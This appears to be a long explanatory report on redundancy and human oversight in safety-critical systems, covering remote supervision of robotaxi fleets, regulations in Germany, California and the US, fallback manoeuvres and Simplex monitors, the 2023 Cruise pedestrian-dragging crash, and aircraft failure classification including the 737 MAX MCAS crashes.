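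Now suppose a power cut makes all the cars send requests at the same moment. With $N$ cars, the average wait becomes $(N-1)m/2$, and the last car waits $(N-1)m$.

| Cars per supervisor | Supervisor busy on a normal day | Average wait on a normal day | Average wait if all ask at once | Longest wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 6 seconds | 9.5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 40 | 33% | 15 seconds | 19.5 minutes | 39 minutes |
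| 80 | 67% | 1 minute | 39.5 minutes | 79 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 2.5 minutes | 49.5 minutes | 99 minutes |

Until the first city-wide event, the records would not show that a wait could reach 39 minutes, so a manager could reasonably conclude from normal days that one supervisor can look after 40 cars.

Staffing is part of redundancy because a car that needs immediate help is no better off with a busy supervisor than with a broken link. At 80 cars per supervisor, the supervisor is initially unavailable for two-thirds of requests on a normal day. A lone supervisor also needs breaks to eat and use the toilet. If these take up 5% of a shift, a second person to cover them would improve the cars' access to help more than another modem would.

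Adding supervisors helps much less when every car needs assistance at once. A second supervisor for the 20 cars reduces the average wait from 9.5 minutes to 4.5. Ensuring that no car waits more than a minute would take ten supervisors, one for every two cars, and would eliminate much of the saving from having no drivers.

The real queue could be worse, because cars that get an answer may soon need another. If each car reaches a dark junction every two minutes, together the 20 cars reach ten a minute. A supervisor who answers one request a minute can keep up only if the cars ask for help at fewer than one junction in ten. When robotaxis are blocking one another, staff may also have to free a particular car first instead of answering requests in the order they arrive. Stanford CIS warns that this may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

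A company can keep staff in reserve for such events, reduce how often its cars request help, or take cars off the road before the queue of requests builds up.

### San Francisco and Wuhan

Waymo chose the last two of these options in San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Since its early days, the company had required its cars to ask for confirmation at dark junctions. This rule had worked in smaller outages, but this time the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

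It then began to update the software to give cars information about regional outages and have them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for police and other first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained. It did not announce any increase in remote staff.

Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, but they also make it less likely that a person will catch a car's mistake at a dark junction. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that they can usually cope. But Waymo has not said in its account how many of those crossings a person had confirmed, how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot work out how many supervisors would have been enough. The order to pull over also depended on the link, so if the mobile networks had failed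 across the whole city, a car could have received neither the answer it was waiting for nor the order to park.

It is unclear why the Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stalled, so it is also unclear whether the same remedy would have helped. If the cars were waiting for answers from remote staff, fewer requests or more staff would have got them moving sooner. If a shared server or a software fault had stopped them, staff could have reassured passengers over the intercom but might not have been able to move any of the cars.

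California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) knew of stranded driverless cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Rules that the DMV finalised on 28 April 2026 require companies to report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it. The report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

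These reports should show how often fleets fail together. But a car that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself does not seem to meet the definition. Many of the delays in San Francisco may have been like this.

### Germany's two sets of rules

German law distinguishes between advising a vehicle remotely and driving it remotely. Under the Road Traffic Act, a self-driving vehicle in an approved area needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely deactivate it and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must have sufficiently stable and secure radio links, and must enter a minimal risk condition if the link breaks or an intruder gains access. These provisions date from July 2021, and an ordinance on approval and operation followed in July 2022, according to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*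 (2024), a draft of the later remote-driving regulation.

The remote-driving regulation covers vehicles that a person steers from a control station. Since the person is the main driver, the requirements for the link and for staffing are stricter:

- The data transmission must have functional redundancy, and the vehicle must detect a lost connection by itself and stop safely.
- A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time and must be physically in Germany.
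- The vehicle's keeper must show that enough qualified remote drivers are available. If there are no longer enough, the authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area.
- The control station must check continuously that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, or ignores a warning to pay attention, the vehicle must stop.

Using one driver per vehicle removes the queue, at least while a vehicle is being driven. It also removes most of the labour saving, unless the driver takes over only for short stretches or moves from one parked vehicle to the next.

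The regulation is less strict about rare events. When the authority decides whether an area is suitable for remote driving, it must disregard shortcomings that appear only under force majeure or in exceptional circumstances. A city-wide power cut might well qualify. The vehicles would still have to stop safely, but an operator could get approval without showing that it could then clear them all from the road. Lawmakers may revisit this approach, because the regulation expires at the end of November 2030. Until then, each keeper must fund independent research into how remote driving affects traffic and drivers and whether the rules are suitable.

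### California and the federal government

California allows one person to support many cars and lets the company set the ratio. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to certify that it continuously monitors each car and its two-way link, using a redundant communications network. The company must also describe its back-ups in case the link fails or deteriorates, and who does what once a car has stopped. Unlike Germany's rules, the provision sets no latency limit. It also does not specify how separate the networks must be, so two mobile operators that share masts might satisfy it.

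The January 2026 version of the California DMV's rules, which the agency revised once more before adopting them, requires companies to describe how they assign requests for help and how they decide how many remote assistants must be available at a given time. These requirements are in the article on testing but also apply to commercial services. The text does not require companies to plan for every car needing help at once, so a company could base its staffing on normal days.

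Two time limits come closer to a real staffing requirement. When emergency services call the company's dedicated line, someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. If officials order cars out of an area, the company must relay the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The 30-second limit is harder to meet in a crisis, because calls about dozens of stranded cars may come in together, while a single message can redirect an entire fleet. The DMV, which previously could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, can now also order it to run shorter hours or fewer cars, which immediately increases the number of supervisors per car.

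Remote operation is still largely unregulated at the US federal level. In a letter of 31 March 2026, Senator Ed Markey (2026) reported that companies differ in where their remote staff work, what qualifications they have and how much latency is acceptable. He asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate. The Transportation Research Board's project *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* starts from the premise that governments understand little about the technical, operational and legal challenges, even though companies already use both methods.

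On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance for automated driving, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as the first update since 2017. One possible chapter is "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and take comments until 31 July 2027, or later if it extends the deadline. The guidance will be voluntary, so it will not require companies to keep a second network or a spare supervisor.

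## Machines that reach a safe state without help

A driverless car that loses its main computer at speed cannot wait for a remote supervisor to respond. It needs a fallback manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state using only onboard equipment. Designers have to decide in advance which faults trigger the manoeuvre, where it should end and which parts must keep working to carry it out.

### From fault to fallback

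The car first has to detect the fault. Its components test themselves and exchange regular signals with each other, and the car does the same with the control centre through regular signals. Its computers also compare measurements that ought to agree, such as the speeds of the four wheels on a straight road. A momentary glitch should not stop the car, so the software usually waits for a fault to persist before acting on it. A longer wait prevents more needless stops but leaves less time for the fallback.

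The car then has to work out what it can still do. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, sorted faults into five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car had left. Cruise (2024) included the list in a filing with a California regulator:

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
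| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

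*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that cars need a hierarchy of this kind to cope with different faults. Under such a hierarchy, a car with less working equipment has less choice about where to stop, so the most serious faults can leave it in the most dangerous places.

To carry out the fallback, the car needs a complete channel unaffected by the fault. A typical design has two power supplies, two units that can each apply the brakes, two sets of windings in the steering motor and a second computer with its own connection to some of the sensors. How the designer connects these parts matters as much as how many there are. If both computers run on supply A and the second brake unit runs on supply B, then when supply A fails, the second brake unit still has power but no computer can command it. The designer should instead connect one computer,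 one brake unit and one set of steering windings to each supply, and separate the supplies so that a short circuit in one cannot drain the other.

The second computer also needs a stopping path as soon as it takes over. The main computer can calculate one several times a second and store it in the second computer, which follows the latest version if the main computer fails. But a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, and another vehicle may move into the path before the car has stopped. The second computer therefore needs enough sensors of its own to detect and brake for anything that enters the path after the main computer fails.

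### Stopping in the lane or leaving the road

A slow shuttle on a private road can be fail-safe. Its designer can fit spring-loaded brakes that engage whenever the power fails, so the shuttle can stop without a working computer. On a fast road, stopping a car wherever it is may be as dangerous as the fault.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies fallback manoeuvres by where they end. The list of parts below follows from what each manoeuvre involves:

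| Manoeuvre | What the car does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without following the lane | The brakes |
| In-lane stop | Brakes while following the lane | Brakes, steering, a computer and sensors that can locate the lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Crosses to the side of the road and stops there | All of these, plus sensors to the side and rear and software that can find a gap in traffic |

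Stopping in a straight line is the simplest option but works badly on a bend. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 96 metres to stop. If it goes straight on a curve with a radius of 500 metres, it starts to leave its lane after about 30 metres and stops about nine metres off course. To stay in its lane, the car needs fail-operational steering.

Stopping on the road shoulder requires a much more capable back-up channel, with perception and planning almost as good as the main channel's. This makes the back-up nearly as complex and expensive. Crossing from the middle lane of a motorway might take 30 seconds, which is still too short to add much risk of a second random fault.

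ISO's published standard sets performance requirements and tests only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. It leaves the road-shoulder stop to a second part, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre for automated driving* (2024), which was still a preliminary project in May 2024. The published part also excludes methods for detecting failures and deciding when to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the situations that might require one.

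A company could therefore build a car that can only stop in its lane and still call the result a minimal risk condition. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two kinds of minimal risk condition. The "attainable" condition is the best one the car can reach given the limits of its automated driving system. The "expected" condition accounts for the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but not those of the driving system. If a car with working brakes and steering stops in a motorway lane beside an empty shoulder because its software cannot change lanes, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one.

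UN negotiators have been discussing the same issue. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the end states in proposed guidance range from stopping in the lane to stopping in the nearest parking space. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, proposes clarifying that driving systems must aim to stop in a safe location whether or not they have a human user to fall back on. A car that tries to do this and fails could still comply with that wording.

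### A simple monitor over a complex controller

So far the fault has been a broken part. A driving system can also issue a dangerous command when every part works, especially if it uses a neural network that nobody can test on every possible scene. Copying the network would only copy its flaws. A common alternative is the Simplex architecture, which combines three components:

- a complex controller, which drives well but which engineers cannot fully verify
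- a simple backup controller, which can only do something safe, such as brake
- a monitor, which switches to the backup controller before the complex one can cause an accident that the backup could no longer prevent

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. The backup controller brakes with deceleration $b$. The monitor checks the situation every $T$ seconds, and between checks the complex controller could accelerate the car by at most $a$. The complex controller can stay in charge as long as the distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

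$$d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check if the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the distance the car then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with $T$ = 0.1 seconds, $a$ = 3 and $b$ = 6 metres per second squared, the monitor has to switch when the obstacle is about 36 metres away. Engineers can verify this rule for every speed and distance without knowing how the complex controller makes decisions.

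*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The aircraft has a complex controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, based on the older and simpler control laws of the 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The monitor may need a higher assurance level than the controller it watches, meaning stronger evidence that it works correctly. If the complex controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the designer wants such a command to take effect no more than once in 100 million hours, the monitor can miss at most one in 100,000 of these commands. If nobody can estimate how often the complex controller issues dangerous commands, the safety argument must depend almost entirely on the monitor and the backup. The monitor can also override a healthy controller, so a fault in it could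 make the car brake hard on a motorway for no reason.

This is why engineers using the usual version, described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), certify the monitor's decision logic and the backup controller in advance but not the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with another approach, which makes no assumptions about the backup controller either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this second kind. Before each step, the system checks whether the complex controller's next command, followed by the backup's plan, would keep the vehicle safe. If so, it carries out the command and saves the plan. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues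 proved that the method is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft. It prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The proof removes the need to certify the backup controller, but the check and its model of how the vehicle moves must still be correct. Every version also depends on accurate information about the surroundings. In the braking example, the monitor takes $d$ from the sensors. If they do not detect the obstacle, the monitor treats the road as clear and the proof offers no protection.

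A cautious monitor also reduces performance, because it switches to the safe backup controller when the complex controller could have kept the system safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes variants that reduce these unnecessary switches by passing information from the safe controller to the complex one. This makes the two controllers less independent, so designers must ensure that a fault cannot spread between them.

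### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, has its own method for dividing a safety requirement between two channels. It grades each requirement from level A, the least demanding, to level D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could happen, and how well the people involved could control the situation. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so requirements for its brakes and steering tend to get high levels.

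Developing a part to level D is expensive, and may be impossible for some complex software. The standard therefore allows a designer to split one requirement between two independent channels, a method called decomposition. "QM" means ordinary quality management, with no special safety process.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | B + B, C + A, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
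| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D as 1 to 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. The numbers describe how rigorously engineers must develop each channel and are not probabilities, so the table does not show that two level B channels are as reliable as one level D channel.

The D + QM split suits a complex controller paired with a monitor. The monitor must meet the whole requirement at level D, while the controller needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement. When a designer splits a requirement between a function and the mechanism that protects it, the standard recommends giving the mechanism the higher level because it is usually smaller and simpler.

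Before using a split, the designer must show that each channel can meet the original requirement by itself. Two brake units may pass this test for the requirement "the car must brake when commanded", because either can stop the car. They fail it for "the car must never brake without a command", because a fault in either unit alone can make the car brake. Both units may therefore need level D for the second requirement even if level B is enough for the first.

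The designer must also show that the channels are sufficiently independent. This means looking for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or the same software library, and for ways a fault in one channel could damage the other. Two identical channels are generally not independent enough. The split does not lower the targets for random hardware failures or the rigour required when integrating the two channels.

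The independence requirement is the weak point. Engineers must analyze how the channels could fail together, and they may overlook a shared cause, as they did with the correlated errors in separately written programs. The standard also addresses malfunctions, so a car can satisfy it and still do harm because its software misinterprets what is happening.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it drove toward a safer place to stop. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and Cruise removed confidential passages before publishing the analysis, but the conclusions are unflattering enough to Cruise to be credible. The table gives the times of the main events, in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

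| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters a crossing against the signal |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 22 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to command braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour and records a collision on its side |
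| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel movement puts it into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise had programmed its cars to choose a response according to what they had hit, where the impact was on the car and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. But the pedestrian was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered her as beside the car and chose a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it moved forward to look for an acceptable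 place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Spare brakes would have made no difference, and a second computer with the same software, sensor data and map would probably have made the car pull over too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and that the car had recently been tracking a person whom another vehicle had just hit. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath it.

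A much cruder check finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, so one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Nobody had designed the check to detect a trapped person, but it worked because it used different information from the software that had wrongly assessed the collision.

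California's DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) said that pulling over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) said an update would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in the roughly five million miles Cruise's cars had driven was between 5% and 39%. Millions of miles of ordinary driving can therefore reveal very little about a fallback that the car rarely uses. Cruise later went out of business, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation.

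### Human control while the machine acts alone

Nobody was steering the Cruise car when it pulled over. On one view, people were still in control, because engineers had decided beforehand how it should respond to a collision and regulators had allowed it on the road. Calvert would call this distal control. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, the reasons a car responds to can also be those of its designers or of legislators. This view is convincing for emergency braking, because no remote supervisor can weigh the options in a quarter of a second, while engineers have months to test them and consult others.

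The objection is that people who decide in advance cannot respond to circumstances as they arise. Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to stay still after hitting a pedestrian, but the instruction failed because the car could not detect that it applied. The car therefore did not meet the tracking condition, even though its program contained the right human reason and no part had broken. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

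The remote staff could not correct the mistake in time. They connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one of them could see and hear the bumps. Their assessment of the situation may have been more accurate than the car's, but the car had started to move a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

The objection is strongest after the first stop. Until then, the car had to act faster than any person could, but afterwards it was standing on a city street with a 25 mph speed limit, where a short wait would mainly have held up traffic. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance in such cases, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise's design was partly a response to criticism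 of robotaxis that had blocked traffic.

A rule that every car must wait for an answer would cause other accidents. A car on rail tracks may have to move before anyone answers, and after a power cut an answer may take half an hour. Designers could instead keep a car still after any collision that might involve a person, unless its location is immediately dangerous. They could also give people at the scene a way to intervene. In San Francisco, emergency responders used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the pedestrian.

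People who control a fallback in advance also need to learn how it performs so that they can correct it. The DMV says that at a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's lawyers concluded that the company had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the meeting, and the DMV did not receive the full video until ten days later.

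## Levels set by the severity of failure: aircraft

No regulation set a figure for how reliably Cruise's cars had to reach a safe state, but airliner manufacturers have to meet such a figure for every dangerous failure they can foresee. Under section 25.1309 of both the American and the European rules for large aircraft, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. Designers work out how much redundancy they need from the severity of the failure, because the section does not prescribe a number of computers or sensors. If they misjudge the severity, they also get the redundancy wrong.

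### Five classes of failure

Designers first list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved. They then put every such "failure condition" into one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the section, gives each class a ceiling on its average probability per hour of flight:

| Class | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
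|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken entertainment screen | None | Yes |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Major | Much more work for the crew or smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
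| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | No |

The ban on single failures is separate from the ceilings. Designers must assume that any one part will fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. If losing a bolt would bring down the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the bolt breaks only once in a trillion hours, a rate far below the ceiling for a catastrophe. The FAA exempts failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, but the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue this. Engine explosions like the one that cut the DC-10's hydraulic systems come under other rules.

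A "single failure" also includes any group of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If an error in a shared program could stop three computers at once, the three count as one part for that error.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough estimate that British regulators made in the 1960s for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. On that basis, Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. The regulators could not practically check this by adding up the probabilities of all the catastrophic failures, so they assumed that there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

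The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers airliners' safety record acceptable. It warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

In October 2003, EASA updated its version to include the recommendations of a group set up to harmonise the European and US rules, but the FAA's revised section took effect only in September 2024, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Some differences remain, mostly in wording.

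### From one in a billion to a fourth computer

Suppose an aircraft would crash if it lost all its flight-control computers. Each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, so its failure rate is $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per hour, and a flight lasts $T = 5$ hours. If $n$ computers all work at take-off and fail independently, the probability per flight hour of losing all of them is approximately

$$P = \frac{(\lambda T)^n}{T}$$

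One computer gives $10^{-4}$, which is 100,000 times the ceiling, and also breaks the ban on single failures. Two give $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 50 times the ceiling. Three give $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$, which is one-fortieth of the ceiling.

But if only 1% of failures have a cause that stops all three computers, such as a software error, the aircraft loses all three at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour. This is 1,000 times the ceiling, and adding more copies of the same computer would not reduce it. The shared error also breaks the ban, since it counts as one failure.

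The designer therefore adds a fourth computer with different hardware and software. The aircraft now crashes only if the shared error stops the first three (probability $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per flight) and the fourth also fails (probability $5 \times 10^{-4}$). Multiplying these probabilities and dividing by the five-hour flight time gives $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, half the permitted rate. In line with Downer's 2009 critique, this result depends on the assumption that the fourth computer is independent of the other three.

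The calculation also assumes that the fourth computer works at take-off. If it sits idle and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 5% of the time without anyone knowing. The risk then rises to $5 \times 10^{-8}$, the same as with two independent computers. The FAA calls such an undetected fault a latent failure. Before 2024, its rules did not stop it from certifying an aircraft that a latent failure could leave one more fault away from disaster.

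The revised section requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical and limits the risk from the rest. One accepted way to meet the limit is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time the fault can stay hidden at or below 1/1000. The fourth computer would then need a check every ten hours. Even if the fault were hidden on one flight in 1,000, the shared error would bring down the aircraft only once in a billion hours. The FAA uses the same figures in its own example.

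### The automatic trim system of the 737 MAX

These calculations start from the severity class, and Boeing put one failure in the wrong class when it developed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one alone could trigger MCAS.

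The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classed MCAS pushing the nose down when it should not as "major" in normal flight. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS, originally meant for higher speeds, to low-speed flight. It checked the change with pilots in a simulator and kept the "major" classification.

The class depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, re-trim the aircraft immediately, and follow memorised procedures. One of these procedures was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor if it kept running.

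"Immediately" meant within about four seconds, with one second allowed to recognise a fault and three to react. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this assumption. The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international team the FAA had asked to examine how the aircraft won approval. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree before the pilot responded.

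The team found no studies to support the four seconds. The figure came from FAA instructions to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and so have to wait before responding to it. Manufacturers seemed to use it to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond to an unexpected fault. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

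A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, criticises Boeing for withholding this test result from the FAA.

### Why one sensor was enough

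Because Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS command as "major", it was allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single failure was allowed to cause it. Boeing could therefore use one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the allowed rate would have been 10,000 times lower, and no single sensor could have been allowed to trigger the command.

Boeing classed one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which limited it to one in ten million flight hours. JATR found that the safety assessment met this limit by assuming a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. The system itself could then fail about once in 10,000 hours. JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 factor came from a method for choosing test flights and was not meant for this calculation. Even without that factor, a single sensor would have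 been permissible, because the ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic failures.

The rules for modified aircraft also made it easy to overlook the sensor. They required Boeing to assess the parts it had changed and any others those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS used their readings, so a sensor fault that had been tolerable on the old aircraft could now push the nose down. JATR recommended that manufacturers also assess anything that could affect a changed part.

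### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook, normally a warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots used the electric trim to raise it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS did this more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

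A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several MCAS commands, the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew then seem to have switched off the motor. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. JATR notes that the hand-operated trim wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and gets further out of trim. About half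 a minute before the crash, the motor seems to have been on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

In both crashes, the first MCAS command lasted nine or ten seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, that moves the stabiliser about two and a half degrees, more than twice as far as Boeing had expected it to move before the pilot responded.

### How a pilot's expected response replaces redundancy

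One faulty sensor had caused both the unwanted command and the alarms that made it harder to diagnose. Boeing had missed this because its simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the broken sensor, so the test pilots felt the nose drop but did not experience the shaking column or the conflicting speed and altitude readings. The sensor fault was a common cause that both triggered the failure and weakened the human back-up.

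Classing the failure as "major" also hid how reliable the pilots had to be. If the sensor triggers an unwanted command once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to recover, then keeping the crash rate to one in a billion hours requires crews to fail no more than once in 10,000 such events. If they fail once in ten, the crash rate is 1,000 times too high. Crews failed to recover on two of the three flights that the NTSB describes. Those flights were chosen because of the crashes, so they cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they make one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

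Nobody had to defend this number, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. A manufacturer must justify a failure rate for a back-up computer, but it can assume that pilots will correct a fault if they can recognise it and correct it without excessive work. Relying on a pilot can therefore lower the severity class of a failure and remove the need for a second sensor, which makes the human back-up look cheaper and more reliable than it is.

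Pilots prevent accidents, and JATR attributes much of aviation's safety record to human capabilities, so giving pilots no credit would be impractical. But designers could first classify each failure as if nobody will respond, and accept a lower severity class only if tests with unprepared people support it.

### What changed before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020. Its review listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. It normally allows only one command each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits that command so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. Boeing also had to change some of the wiring, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

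With two sensors that must agree, one faulty sensor can no longer make MCAS push the nose down, but it can switch MCAS off, because the software cannot tell which sensor is right. This is a sensible trade-off if losing MCAS is much less dangerous than an unwanted command, and Boeing had classed the loss of MCAS as "minor". If the aircraft needed MCAS to stay in the air, it would have needed a third sensor or some other way to identify the faulty one.

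### Who checked Boeing's assumptions

The FAA could have challenged the class, but it had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that some delegation is unavoidable, because only the engineers who work on a system know it well enough to judge it. Even firing birds into an engine to test its strength involves disputed judgments about which speed does the most damage. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of delegated engineers for each FAA certification employee rose from about three to 11, and it exceeded 30 in some specialities. Downer concludes that the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft themselves.

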